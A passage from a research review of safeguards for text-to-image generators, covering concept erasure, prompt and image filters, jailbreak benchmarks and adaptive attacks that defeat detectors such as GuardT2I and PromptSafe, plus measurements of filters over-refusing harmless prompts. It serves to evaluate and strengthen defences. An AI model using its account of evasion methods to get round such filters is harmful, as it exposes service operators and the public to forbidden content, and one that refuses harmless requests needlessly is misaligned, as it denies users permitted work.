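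*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) tested whether a generator altered to erase an object or style would still complete a picture of it that the original model had begun. A classifier recognised the erased object or style in 9.4% of cases for the paper's own method, HiRM, compared with 42.7% for UCE and between 21% and 37% for versions of ESD.

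Even a successful method may suppress a concept without removing everything that supports it. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) audited six erasure methods by adding signals from the original model to the altered model's internal activity, without changing the prompts or weights. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of tests, depending on the method, while random signals of the same size restored it in at most 6%. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters were much harder to restore.

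The added signals carried information about the concept, so they may have supplied some of what the altered models had lost rather than revealing what they retained. An ordinary user of a hosted service also cannot change a model's internal activity. The audit is therefore evidence that the altered models could still turn such a signal into a picture, but it does not show that a prompt could produce the signal.

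### Disciplined Diffusion

Two systems from 2026 are designed to correct the result when a request gets through. Disciplined Diffusion, published in May, begins much like an embedding-based filter. A small network transforms the prompt's CLIP embedding, and the system compares the transformed embedding with the 11 nearest examples from a harmful collection and the 11 nearest from a harmless one. A second network turns the comparison into a safety score.

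If the score is too low, the system generates the picture but does not yet show it to the user. It adds noise to one patch of the latent image at a time, decodes the picture again, and measures how far the picture's similarity to the harmful examples falls. A large fall means the patch contributed to the harmful content. The system then blurs the patches that contributed most. Because the user always receives a picture, an attacker learns less than they would from a refusal.

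This removed 96.7% to 99.7% of exposed body parts across four sets of prompts, while ESD removed 63.9% to 85.3%. The CLIP score for harmless captions was 24.45, almost the same as the unaltered generator's.

Other results in the paper are less favourable. The complete system scores 99.5% on one set of prompts in the main comparison, but 92.8% on the same set in a test of the system's components. Stable Diffusion's own image checker still classed the pictures from 14% to 24% of adversarial prompts as harmful, depending on the prompts and the threshold. These figures can differ from the scores above because they count prompts rather than body parts and come from a different detector. The description of the method is also inconsistent. The final step is a blur, but Zhang, Zhu and colleagues describe sample outputs as unblurred pictures with fully clothed figures, which blurring could not produce.

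### DiSCO

DiSCO, published in August, needs no access to the generator's weights or embeddings. It starts when an image checker finds that the first picture is unsafe. A language model then proposes words to add to the end of the prompt, the generator makes a rough picture from each proposal, and DiSCO keeps the proposals whose pictures score highest on

$$J=\frac{1-\lambda}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x_i^+))-\frac{\lambda}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x_j^-))$$

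Here $x$ is the trial picture and $\phi$ is CLIP's image encoder. The $x_i^+$ and $x_j^-$ are safe and unsafe reference pictures, drawn from sets of 25 each that were made by the same generator and labelled by people. The constant $\lambda$ balances closeness to the safe pictures against distance from the unsafe ones. With $\lambda=0.5$, a trial picture whose average similarity is 0.6 to the safe references and 0.7 to the unsafe ones scores $-0.05$. A picture with averages of 0.65 and 0.5 scores 0.075, so DiSCO ranks it higher.

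Across four unprotected generators and four with existing defences, DiSCO lowered the average attack success rate from 32.9% to 18.8%. It worked best when added to another defence. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 the rate fell from 67.1% to 46.2%, and on the version altered by ESD it fell from 11.7% to 4.8%.

Much of this improvement comes from trying again with a longer prompt. In a separate test on 340 prompts whose first picture was unsafe, adding random words left 73.2% unsafe and DiSCO left 63.1%. DiSCO's search accounted for about 10 of the 37 percentage points by which it reduced unsafe pictures.

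The comparison also used the same detector to trigger DiSCO and to judge its results, so withholding every flagged picture would have cut the success rate to zero by that measure. DiSCO's advantage over withholding is that the user gets a picture instead of a refusal. Each correction takes 180 trial pictures of four steps each, or 720 steps, enough for 14 pictures at Stable Diffusion's default of 50 steps.

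### The cost to harmless images

A prompt filter wrongly refuses some harmless requests and leaves the others untouched. An altered generator refuses nothing, but it can make every picture slightly worse. Three teams measured this with CLIP scores on COCO captions. Their absolute scores differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Test | Unaltered | ESD | SLD-Max | SafeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
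| Qi and colleagues | 28.41 | 27.76 | 27.28 | 28.33 |
| Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | 24.56 | 23.97 | 23.03 | 24.33 |
| Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues | 26.5 | 25.7 | 24.5 | not tested |

The teams agree that SafeGen damages ordinary images the least and the strongest setting of SLD damages them the most. But an average over everyday captions can hide serious damage to a few subjects. For example, harmless portraits and sexual images both depend on the model's ability to draw skin, so erasing nudity can spoil pictures of people while leaving landscapes unchanged.

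*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) argues that some of this damage is unavoidable. It proves a theorem that robust erasure must degrade related concepts, because their representations inside the model overlap. The tiger in the earlier example is a simple case, because the edit could not change "cat" completely without changing everything that shared its direction. The size of the loss depends on the overlap, so the theorem allows a small loss for a concept with few close relatives.

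Erasure methods still differ greatly in how much they damage the generator's ability to draw other subjects. *Localized Concept Erasure* reports that a classifier recognised unrelated subjects in 81.1% of HiRM's pictures, compared with about 52% for two other robust methods. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) found that many erasure methods either suppress neighbouring concepts or let the erased one return. Its own method blocked the erased concept, and the generator could still draw a tow truck, a closely related subject.

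### Retraining by the owners of open weights

Changing the weights is most attractive for models that anyone can download, because their filters are the easiest to remove. But anyone who has the weights can also train them further. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Liu and Zhang (2025) in which light fine-tuning restored erased concepts. Filtering the training data has the same weakness, since anyone with the weights can train the model on the images that were left out.

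A method called IMMA is meant to prevent this by changing the weights in advance so that later fine-tuning is less effective. It cannot protect a model whose unaltered version is already public. Someone who wants Stable Diffusion 1.4 without erasure, for example, can use the original weights.

Users of a hosted service can do neither. The operator can then combine an altered generator with a prompt filter, so that the generator limits the harm from requests the filter misses.

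## How often adversarial prompts defeat a complete system

Testing a single safeguard does not show how often an adversarial prompt defeats a service that uses several. *JailbreakDiffBench*, presented by Jin and colleagues at a computer vision conference in October 2025, tests filters separately and then tests a complete system.

### The prompts and their labels

The benchmark contains 15,750 prompts. Of these, 10,000 are harmless requests from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion. Another 3,750 are harmful requests in ordinary language, which Jin and colleagues gathered from I2P, internet forums and several research collections. These harmful requests fall into nine categories, including sexual content, violence, disinformation and copyright infringement. The remaining 2,000 prompts come from MMA-Diffusion and were made with gradients. Half are in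 their original form, and half are versions with the non-dictionary strings removed.

Five annotators labelled each prompt independently. At least three had to agree, and they discussed any case without a majority.

Many labels in older test sets turned out to be wrong. Jin and colleagues had collected 8,797 supposedly harmful prompts, and the annotators classed 36.8% of them as safe or irrelevant, including 36.3% of those from I2P. A further 35.1% of I2P concerned copyright, which its original labels do not cover, and relabelling reduced its share of sexual prompts from 17.7% to 2.6%. A filter may be right to let through a prompt that the annotators classed as safe or irrelevant, so miss rates measured on I2P can be too high. Tests that count harmful pictures are less affected, because the annotators judged only the wording, and a generator can draw nudity that the prompt did not request.

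*T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a second benchmark, with 6,432 harmful prompts in 14 categories. Zhang and colleagues ran each candidate prompt on two generators and discarded it if people could not find the intended harmful content in the pictures. Automatic detectors later flagged 74% of the pictures that eight generators made from these prompts, compared with 32% for I2P.

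### What the prompt filters caught

The table shows how often eight of the filters in JailbreakDiffBench blocked each kind of prompt. NSFW-Text-Classifier and DistilBERT Text Checker are small trained classifiers.

| Filter | Plain sexual prompts | Gradient-made prompts | Cleaned versions | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 30.5% | 13.2% | 13.6% | 1.6% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 86.9% | 98.1% | 93.7% | 14.6% |
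| DistilBERT Text Checker | 75.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 69.7% | 70.7% | 69.5% | 0.14% |
| Microsoft Azure moderation | 45.9% | 63.0% | 58.0% | 0.24% |
| Google moderation | 71.4% | 83.5% | 76.8% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89.8% | 98.5% | 87.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 99.1% | 87.5% | 54.8% |

The gradient-made prompts defeated the word list, as their developers intended, but every other filter caught them at least as often as it caught plain sexual requests. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own tests. Their explanation is that the attack replaces the forbidden words, but the prompt as a whole still conveys the subject, which a classifier trained on meaning can recognise.

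MMA-Diffusion's developers finished these prompts before Jin and colleagues chose the filters in the table, so the prompts were not designed to evade NSFW-Text-Classifier or GPT-4o-mini. The 98% catch rate therefore applies only to this published collection. Only an adaptive test can measure how well the same filter performs against someone who is trying to defeat it.

The filters also used different definitions of harm. Jin and colleagues gave the GPT models the benchmark's categories as instructions, while the moderation services applied their owners' policies. OpenAI's service caught only 5% of the copyright prompts and 16% of the disinformation prompts, probably because it was not built to detect them. These misses lowered its overall catch rate to 43.8%, but they are weak evidence of how well it resists adversarial wording.

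Llama-Guard-3 caught none of the harmful prompts and blocked none of the harmless ones, probably because of an error in the set-up. Its AUC was 0.66, so its scores partly separated the two groups, and a different threshold would have caught some of the harmful prompts.

### Detecting gibberish

Cleaning the prompts lowered GPT-4o-mini's catch rate by about 11 percentage points and NSFW-Text-Classifier's by about 4. The nonsense strings had therefore made the prompts easier to detect. A defender can look for such strings directly by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict:

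$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

Here $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the prompt's tokens and $P$ is the probability that the language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Suppose a ten-token prompt has eight such tokens and two nonsense tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 229, because the ordinary tokens bring down the average. The perplexity of the two nonsense tokens alone is 100,000. Some filters therefore compute perplexity over a short window that moves along the text.

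*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this defence, when used for Google's chatbot, worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

Image prompts are also harder to filter by perplexity, because many are lists rather than sentences. Zhang and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 2,587 for I2P, whose prompts came from ordinary users, and 86 for their own prompts, which a language model had rewritten into clear descriptions. A threshold suited to normal prose would therefore block many harmless image prompts.

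A language model can also check whether a prompt looks like nonsense. Jin and colleagues instructed one version of their GPT-4o-mini filter to block random strings, odd repetitions and encoded text as well as harmful requests. This version needs no perplexity threshold, but it could block misspelt or unusual prompts from honest users, and the paper doesn't report its false positive rate separately.

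### Passing the filters and succeeding

Jin and colleagues report two rates for a complete system. The bypass rate is the share of adversarial prompts that pass both checks, and the attack success rate is the share that pass both and also produce a harmful picture. For $N$ adversarial prompts $p_1,\dots,p_N$ and the pictures $x_1,\dots,x_N$ made from them, the rates are

$$\text{bypass}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}C_p(p_k)\,C_i(x_k)\qquad\text{success}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}C_p(p_k)\,C_i(x_k)\,J(x_k)$$

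In one test, 228 of 400 adversarial prompts passed both the prompt filter and the image checker, a bypass rate of 57%. Only 33 of the 400 passed both checks and led to pictures that the judge classed as harmful, a success rate of 8.25%. The other 195 prompts passed because they no longer led to anything harmful, so blocking them would have been a mistake.

Jin and colleagues' definition of success also requires the picture to match the original request, but the formula for their reported success rate leaves this out, so a harmful picture of something else counts as a success. The success rate under the full definition would be the same or lower.

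The bypass rate depends on which checks a study includes. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of prompts that require knowledge of particular cultures, reports results for each check separately. On a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 92.1% of its comparison prompts passed the prompt filter, 91.4% passed the image checker and 83.6% passed both. A prompt can pass these checks without producing a harmful picture, so none of these figures is a success rate.

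Research on chatbots has the same problem. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that a reply can contain toxic language without answering the harmful request, or answer it in neutral language. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), simply repeating harmful requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the test looked only for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50% when a language model evaluated the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review.

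The choice of measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. *InGuard* reports tests of five recent generators, without filters, on two older sets of adversarial prompts. The generators produced pornographic images 45% to 60% of the time for Ring-A-Bell and 1% to 26% of the time for MMA-Diffusion. Against Jin and colleagues' complete system, which included a prompt filter, MMA-Diffusion succeeded several times more often than Ring-A-Bell.

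### Results for the complete system

Jin and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests from each of eight categories, leaving out copyright because people found it hard to verify. They used five published attack methods to rewrite the 400 requests. GPT-4o-mini checked the prompts, and a classifier called Multihead Detector checked the pictures. GPT-4o then judged whether the pictures that got through were harmful, and people reviewed the ones it judged harmful.

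The table gives the lowest and highest rates across seven generators, which range from Stable Diffusion 1.5 to FLUX.1 [dev].

| Method | How it finds wording | Passed both checks | Harmful picture | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | Gradients | 4.25–5.25% | 4.25–5.25% | 4.00–5.00% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Search using an encoder's weights | 0.50–0.75% | 0.50–0.75% | 0–0.50% |
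| SneakyPrompt | Repeated trials | 6.75–8.25% | 6.75–8.25% | 6.25–8.25% |
| DACA | Rewriting by a language model | 54.00–58.50% | 4.75–8.25% | 4.25–8.00% |
| PGJ | Rewriting by a language model | 49.75–52.25% | 1.75–6.00% | 1.25–5.50% |

DACA and PGJ rewrite a request in plain language. Their prompts passed both checks about half the time, but most of the resulting pictures were harmless. The rewriting had usually removed the forbidden subject from the picture as well as the words. MMA-Diffusion's prompts rarely passed, but overall they succeeded about as often as DACA's and PGJ's. Jin and colleagues attribute Ring-A-Bell's very low rate to random tokens, which a language model easily detects.

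These percentages are based on few successes. MMA-Diffusion succeeded with 17 to 21 of the 400 prompts, depending on the generator. For 19 successes, the 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 7%, so the differences between most of the methods could be due to chance. Testing seven generators adds less certainty than seven independent tests would, because all seven tests started from the same 400 requests and used the same filters.

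The bypass rates for MMA-Diffusion, Ring-A-Bell and SneakyPrompt are also suspicious. They equal the success rates exactly on all seven generators, which would mean every picture that got through was harmful. This is possible, but no more than 68% of MMA-Diffusion's pictures on any generator matched the original request. Jin and colleagues may have counted a prompt from these methods as passing only if it also produced a harmful picture. If so, the true bypass rates are higher, but the success rates are unaffected.

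The human reviewers could reject pictures that GPT-4o had wrongly called harmful, but they did not look for harmful pictures it had missed. In a separate test on 5,439 harmful pictures, GPT-4o recognised 86.4%. If it recognised the same share here, DACA's 32 confirmed successes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 would imply about 37 real ones, raising the success rate from 8% to 9.3%. The correction could be larger, because these pictures had already passed one image checker and may have been harder to recognise as harmful.

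That image checker was fairly weak. Multihead Detector caught 53.5% of the same 5,439 pictures and wrongly flagged 4.2% of 6,000 harmless ones. GPT-4o had a false positive rate of 2.9%, so using it as the image checker could have stopped more of the successful attacks. Jin and colleagues did not test the complete system with each safeguard removed in turn, so their results do not show how much each one contributed.

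### The results of T2I-RiskyPrompt

Zhang and colleagues tested safeguards individually and together. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 700 harmful prompts, 50 per category. The generator made two pictures per prompt, and they counted an attack as successful if at least one picture was harmful and got past the safeguards. The table shows the success rates without an attack, with MMA-Diffusion, and with MJA, a method that rewrites requests as metaphors.

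| Safeguard | No attack | MMA-Diffusion | MJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 2% | 64% | 41% |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 19% | 23% | 52% |
| Image checker for nudity | 67% | 76% | 79% |
| Image checker for other harms (Q16) | 47% | 58% | 54% |
| All four together | 0% | 5% | 25% |

Here, too, the gradient-based prompts defeated a word list but gained little against NSFW-Text-Classifier, which Jin and colleagues also tested. They succeeded against it 23% of the time, compared with 19% for the original requests. The classifier's main weakness was its narrow coverage. On the full set of prompts, without any attack, harmful pictures got past it for 63% of the prompts about company logos and 59% of those about cartoon characters, but for only 1% of the explicitly pornographic ones.

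Without an attack, the word list caught a larger share of harmful prompts than it would on a real service, because Zhang and colleagues compiled it from frequent words in the same benchmark they tested it on. The generic list in JailbreakDiffBench caught only 16% of all harmful prompts.

MMA-Diffusion's success rate with all four safeguards is 5%, close to the 4.25% to 5.25% that Jin and colleagues reported. The agreement is partly luck, since the studies used different filters, judges and requests. Counting a prompt as successful when either of its two pictures is harmful also raises the rate. A 5% rate per prompt would correspond to about 2.5% per picture if the two pictures were independent.

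MJA's 25% success rate is the highest against a complete system in either benchmark. JailbreakDiffBench did not test this method, and the two studies agree much more closely on DACA and PGJ, which succeeded 3% and 5% of the time against Zhang and colleagues' four safeguards combined. Several of Zhang's team also developed MJA, so they knew how to get the best results from it. A language model might have recognised more of MJA's metaphors, but their combined system did not use one to check prompts. The result is still evidence that readable rewriting is a greater threat to these filters than wording generated with gradients.

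The figures are less certain for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues describe the 700 prompts as a random sample, but the combined safeguards let through 8.9% of the full benchmark. About 62 prompts in a random sample of this size should therefore have succeeded without any attack, while the reported rates imply that only one did. The researchers may have chosen prompts that the filters already blocked, which is reasonable for testing attacks but is not random. Second, the automatic judge recognised 91.8% of harmful pictures when it had a description of what to look for, but this figure does not measure how often it labelled harmless pictures as harmful.

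### What blocking costs harmless users

A filter's false positive rate matters more than its catch rate when harmful prompts are rare. The table applies the overall rates from JailbreakDiffBench to a hypothetical service that receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmless flagged per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 156 | 15,500 | 99 |
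| OpenAI moderation | 438 | 1,400 | 3 |
| DistilBERT Text Checker | 635 | 22,200 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with worked examples | 766 | 66,700 | 87 |
| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 835 | 146,000 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 908 | 547,600 | 603 |

Compared with OpenAI's service, NSFW-Text-Classifier would catch about 400 more harmful prompts and flag about 145,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 365 for each extra harmful prompt. Let $r$ be the share of prompts that are harmful, $q$ the filter's catch rate and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of flagged prompts that are really harmful is then

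$$\frac{rq}{rq+(1-r)f}$$

If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful ($r=0.001$), only 0.6% of the prompts flagged by NSFW-Text-Classifier are harmful, compared with 24% for OpenAI's service. If one prompt in ten were harmful, the figure for NSFW-Text-Classifier would rise to 39%. A filter can therefore be useless on a general service but reasonable for checking accounts already under suspicion.

More than a third of the harmful prompts used to measure the catch rates in this calculation were adversarial. On the nine ordinary categories, weighted by size, NSFW-Text-Classifier caught 77% of prompts and OpenAI's service caught 30%. On an image generator where few people use adversarial prompts, both would catch a smaller share of harmful prompts than the table shows.

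The false positive rates could also be higher in practice. Jin and colleagues say they selected some of DiffusionDB's most harmless prompts, but a real service also receives harmless requests close to forbidden subjects.

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested complete systems on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for a tutorial on blowing up infrastructure with fireworks in the video game Minecraft. The average refusal rate ranged from 2.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with an image checker to 51.7% for the web version of OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Systems that handled harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.898).

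Newer detectors may wrongly block fewer harmless prompts. Li and colleagues adapted their detector, which monitors the image-generating network, to 200 of the OVERT prompts and tested it on 1,600 others. It wrongly blocked 5.27% of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but did worse on Stable Diffusion 3.5. In *AtelierEval* (2026), a study of how well people and language models write image prompts, a filter based on GPT-5.2 flagged only 2 of 7,200 prompts (about 280 per million), both harmless. Because the study's tasks were designed to be safe, the result doesn't show how often the filter catches harmful prompts and gives little evidence about how it handles borderline ones.

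## Whether defences hold against a tester who knows them

Researchers made most of the prompts in the tests above to defeat earlier safeguards, so a new detector can score well on them without being hard to defeat. It may have learned to detect features common in one published collection, such as garbled strings, which the next attacker can leave out. An adaptive test avoids this problem because the tester knows how the defence works and tries to defeat that specific defence.

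Defences for image classifiers have repeatedly failed against testers who know them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten methods for detecting altered images, and found that properties thought to be intrinsic to such images were not. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observed that other researchers soon show that most proposed defences are flawed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted adaptive tests, which use attacks designed for the specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that testers must tune the test to each defence and cannot automate it, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen.

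Defences for language models have also failed against adapted attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two of the defences, as few as 1% of a fixed set of old attacks succeeded, compared with over 95% of the adapted ones.

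### What a fair test requires

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed with knowledge of the defence, after the defence has been completely specified. The attacker is limited only by the threat model, which states what access they are assumed to have. If the developers change the defence, they need to test it again.

The tester must also try hard. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence offers no fundamental security if a cluster of ordinary processors can defeat it in a day. They found gradient-based methods unreliable against language models and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. Their study also included a contest with more than 500 human participants, who succeeded in every scenario.

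An attacker can try several methods on the same request, so a fair score counts the request as a success if any of them works. Let $s_a(k)$ be 1 if method $a$ succeeds on request $k$ and 0 otherwise. For $N$ requests, the two ways of scoring are

$$\max_a\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_a(k)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\max_a s_a(k)$$

If one method succeeds on 10 of 100 requests and another succeeds on 10 different ones, each method's success rate is 10%, but at least one method succeeds on 20% of the requests. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends the second, stricter score.

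A tester of an image generator has to judge success by the final picture. If the system rewrites flagged prompts instead of refusing them, the tester also has to check the pictures those prompts produce.

### SafeGuider's adaptive tests

Qi and colleagues tested SafeGuider with full knowledge of the generator and the detector. They started from the P4D prompts, which succeeded 87.22% of the time on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4. With SafeGuider, 0.46% of the prompts passed the detector and produced nudity.

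Adapting the prompts raised this rate only slightly. A simple attempt to confuse the detector about where the text ended left it at 0.46%. The rate was 0.98% when the tester aimed only to pass the detector, and 1.84% with the best balance between passing it and producing nudity. These percentages roughly fit a set of 218 prompts, in which 0.46% is one prompt and 1.84% is four. The 95% confidence interval for four successes runs from about 0.5% to 5%, but it accounts only for chance variation, and a better test might succeed more often.

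The success rate also leaves out the flagged prompts, which SafeGuider shortens and still uses to generate images. In a separate test on P4D, shortening the prompts removed 82.57% of the nudity.

In *AEGIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted unsafe final images instead. With SafeGuider in place, they found nudity in 22% of the images from Ring-A-Bell's prompts, although almost none of these prompts had passed the detector in Qi and colleagues' own test. The rewritten prompts probably account for much of the gap. However, Huang and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own defence, and may have configured SafeGuider differently than Qi and colleagues did.

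### The conflict between hiding and keeping meaning

Qi and colleagues attribute the low success rates to a conflict between the tester's two aims, passing the detector and generating a harmful image. A prompt that passes the detector has usually lost its harmful meaning in the embeddings, so the generator doesn't produce a harmful image.

Yang and colleagues give a similar explanation for GuardT2I, which translates the embeddings into words and compares the result with the original prompt. They adapted 100 prompts to GuardT2I in six runs, each balancing the two aims differently. The table shows three of these runs and two of SafeGuider's.

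| Defence and emphasis of the test | Passed the filter | Harmful pictures among those that passed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGuider, harmful picture only | 0.46% | 100% | 0.46% |
| SafeGuider, passing only | 7.34% | 13.33% | 0.98% |
| GuardT2I, least emphasis on passing | 33% | 36% | 12% |
| GuardT2I, equal emphasis | 62% | 26% | 16% |
| GuardT2I, most emphasis on passing | 71% | 13% | 9% |

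With both defences, prompts that pass more often produce harmful pictures less often. This conflict protected GuardT2I much less than the other defence. The highest success rate against GuardT2I was 16%, which rose to 24% when Yang and colleagues doubled the computing time to about half an hour per prompt. They did not report a longer run, so the rate might rise further with more time.

The 16% is also the highest success rate among the six runs. A tester who used all six would have succeeded on at least 16 of the 100 prompts, and on as many as 75 if no two runs succeeded on the same prompt. Yang and colleagues did not publish the combined figure.

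Wang and colleagues tested AEIOU, which looks for harmful content in the text encoder's individual attention heads. A tester with only black-box access failed in all 100 attempts, although the true success rate could be as high as about 3%. A tester who knew the defence and had a copy of the text encoder succeeded with 28% of requests according to human judges and 31% according to a classifier. Without AEIOU, when the model had only a check for sensitive words, the figures were 75% and 79%.

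Wang and colleagues then added 25 successful prompts to AEIOU's training data and gave them extra weight, which reduced the attack's success rate to 6–7%. Combining AEIOU with the concept-erasure method ESD reduced it to zero, compared with 10–13% for ESD alone. But the tester had adapted the prompts to AEIOU and not to ESD, so this was not a full adaptive test of the combination.

The adaptive test of AEIOU needed nearly 50 gigabytes of memory, compared with less than 10 for the ordinary attack. This makes the adaptive attack harder for casual attackers, but they can rent suitable hardware.

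The three detectors cannot be ranked from these figures, because the teams used different prompts, judges and amounts of effort. SafeGuider's 1.84% could reflect a stronger detector or a weaker test. Running Wang and colleagues' test on SafeGuider would help distinguish these explanations.

### When the conflict can fail

The conflict is complete only if the detector blocks every embedding from which the generator would draw the forbidden subject. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and the generator draws the subject whenever the first number, $e_1$, is above 0.7. The detector has learned a slightly different rule and blocks a prompt when

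$$0.8e_1+0.6e_2>0.5$$

A plain request at $(0.8,0)$ scores 0.64, so the detector blocks it. Reducing the first number to 0.6 lowers the score to 0.48, which passes, but the generator no longer draws the subject. Qi and colleagues describe this conflict. A prompt at $(0.8,-0.3)$ avoids the conflict because it scores 0.46 and the generator still draws the subject. How much this gap matters in practice depends on whether any text has an embedding there and how hard that text is to find.

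SafeGuider could have gaps of this kind because it classifies only one row of the embedding table. Qi and colleagues replaced that row with one from a harmless prompt, and the altered table could pass the detector. They argue that this is no threat because the encoder computes the rows together, so no prompt would produce the altered table. Their argument rules out that exact table, but not every prompt whose embeddings are close to it.

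The conflict also depends on the harmful meaning being recognisable in the text's embeddings. Huang and colleagues studied prompts in ordinary, harmless language that describe something that looks like a forbidden subject. They found that the generator's internal activity resembled its activity for a harmless prompt in the early steps, then moved towards its activity for an explicit one. With SafeGuider, 37% of the pictures from these prompts contained nudity, compared with 98% without a defence.

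A detector trained on suitable examples could still learn to recognise such prompts by their embeddings and block them, but it might also block innocent requests for things that look similar.

AEGIS, a defence by Huang and colleagues, works during image generation. It identifies the attention heads through which harmful content enters the picture and changes their output when it resembles a harmful reference. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this reduced the nudity rate for harmless-looking prompts to 3%. In an adaptive test, the tester reduced the activity that AEGIS monitors, but the share of harmful pictures stayed near zero.

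This suggests that the conflict is stronger when a defence monitors the picture as it forms. But the tester could alter only a small part of each prompt, and AEGIS was much weaker on the newer generator FLUX.1, where about 40% of the pictures from the harmless-looking prompts contained nudity even when the tester did not adapt the attack to AEGIS.

### PromptSafe

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, found that their defence weakened markedly when they tested it with full knowledge of how it worked. PromptSafe places a learned safety prompt, the embedding $v^*$, before the embeddings of the user's prompt to steer the picture away from harmful content.

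To train it, Jing and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful prompts as safe ones with similar meanings, and kept 572 pairs. For each pair, the image-making network estimates the noise for the harmful prompt ($\epsilon^m$), for the safe version ($\epsilon^s$), and for the harmful prompt with the safety prompt in front ($\tilde\epsilon^m$). Training adjusts $v^*$ to reduce

$$L=\max\bigl(0,\;\|\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^s\|^2-\|\tilde\epsilon^m-\epsilon^m\|^2+M\bigr)$$

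The loss is zero once the squared distance from $\tilde\epsilon^m$ to the safe estimate is smaller than the squared distance to the harmful one by at least the margin $M$. With $M=0.5$, the loss is zero if these distances are 0.2 and 0.9, and 0.7 if they are 0.6 and 0.4. A second term keeps the safety prompt from changing the pictures that safe prompts produce.

The gate is a small network that gives the user's prompt a harmfulness score $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The system uses $\gamma v^*$ in place of $v^*$, so a harmless prompt receives little of the correction. The average score was 0.99 for harmful prompts and 0.07 for harmless ones. In the main tests, PromptSafe reduced the share of unsafe images from 38.19% to 2.36%, averaged over four kinds of harmful content.

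In the full-knowledge tests, the share of unsafe images started at 6.25%, probably because Jing and colleagues used a differently trained version. It rose to 9.13% when they interfered with the training of the safety prompt, and to 11.00% when they misled the gate. The gate's accuracy fell from 99.13% to 69.63% on harmful prompts and from 93.00% to 81.50% on harmless ones. Unsafe images increased less than the gate's errors, partly because harmful prompts still scored 0.59 on average, which kept more than half of the correction in place. Jing and colleagues nevertheless claim resilience under adaptive attacks in their abstract.

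Neither test used prompts that a person could type. One interfered with the developer's training process, which requires access that users of a service do not have. In the other, which tested the gate, Jing and colleagues altered a summary embedding of the prompt. The gate could then receive a misleading summary while the full table of embeddings kept the harmful meaning, so an attacker would not face the conflict between hiding that meaning and keeping it.

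Qi and colleagues dismissed a similar manipulation of SafeGuider because no prompt could produce it. PromptSafe's results therefore show how much the defence depends on its gate, but they don't measure how often a typed prompt could mislead the gate.

### What a defence paper should publish

A claim that a defence is robust should apply to one fixed version of it, with its threshold and its false positive rate on ordinary users' harmless prompts. Yang and colleagues suggest strengthening GuardT2I with a stricter threshold, but this would also block more harmless prompts.

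A paper that proposes a defence should state what the tester knew and show how the tester's success rate changed with effort, up to the point where more effort stopped helping. It should also report how the same tester fared against the unprotected generator and against another defence, because an attack that defeats nothing may be weak. Besides gradient-based searches, the test should include attempts by people and language models to rewrite the requests, because readable prompts have defeated some complete systems more often than gradient-made ones.

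People should judge the final pictures, including those from prompts that the defence rewrote. The paper should give the numbers of requests and successes as well as percentages, and count a request as a success if any permitted attempt worked.

Researchers with no stake in the defence should also repeat the test, which requires the developers to release the code and trained weights. The developers can share the successful prompts privately with those researchers instead of publishing them in the paper.

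## Whether laboratory results carry over to commercial services

In most of the tests described so far, the tester had a copy of the generator and often of the filter. Users of ChatGPT or Gemini have neither, so a gradient-based attack on these services depends on transfer from an open model. Researchers have reported some transfer to commercial services.

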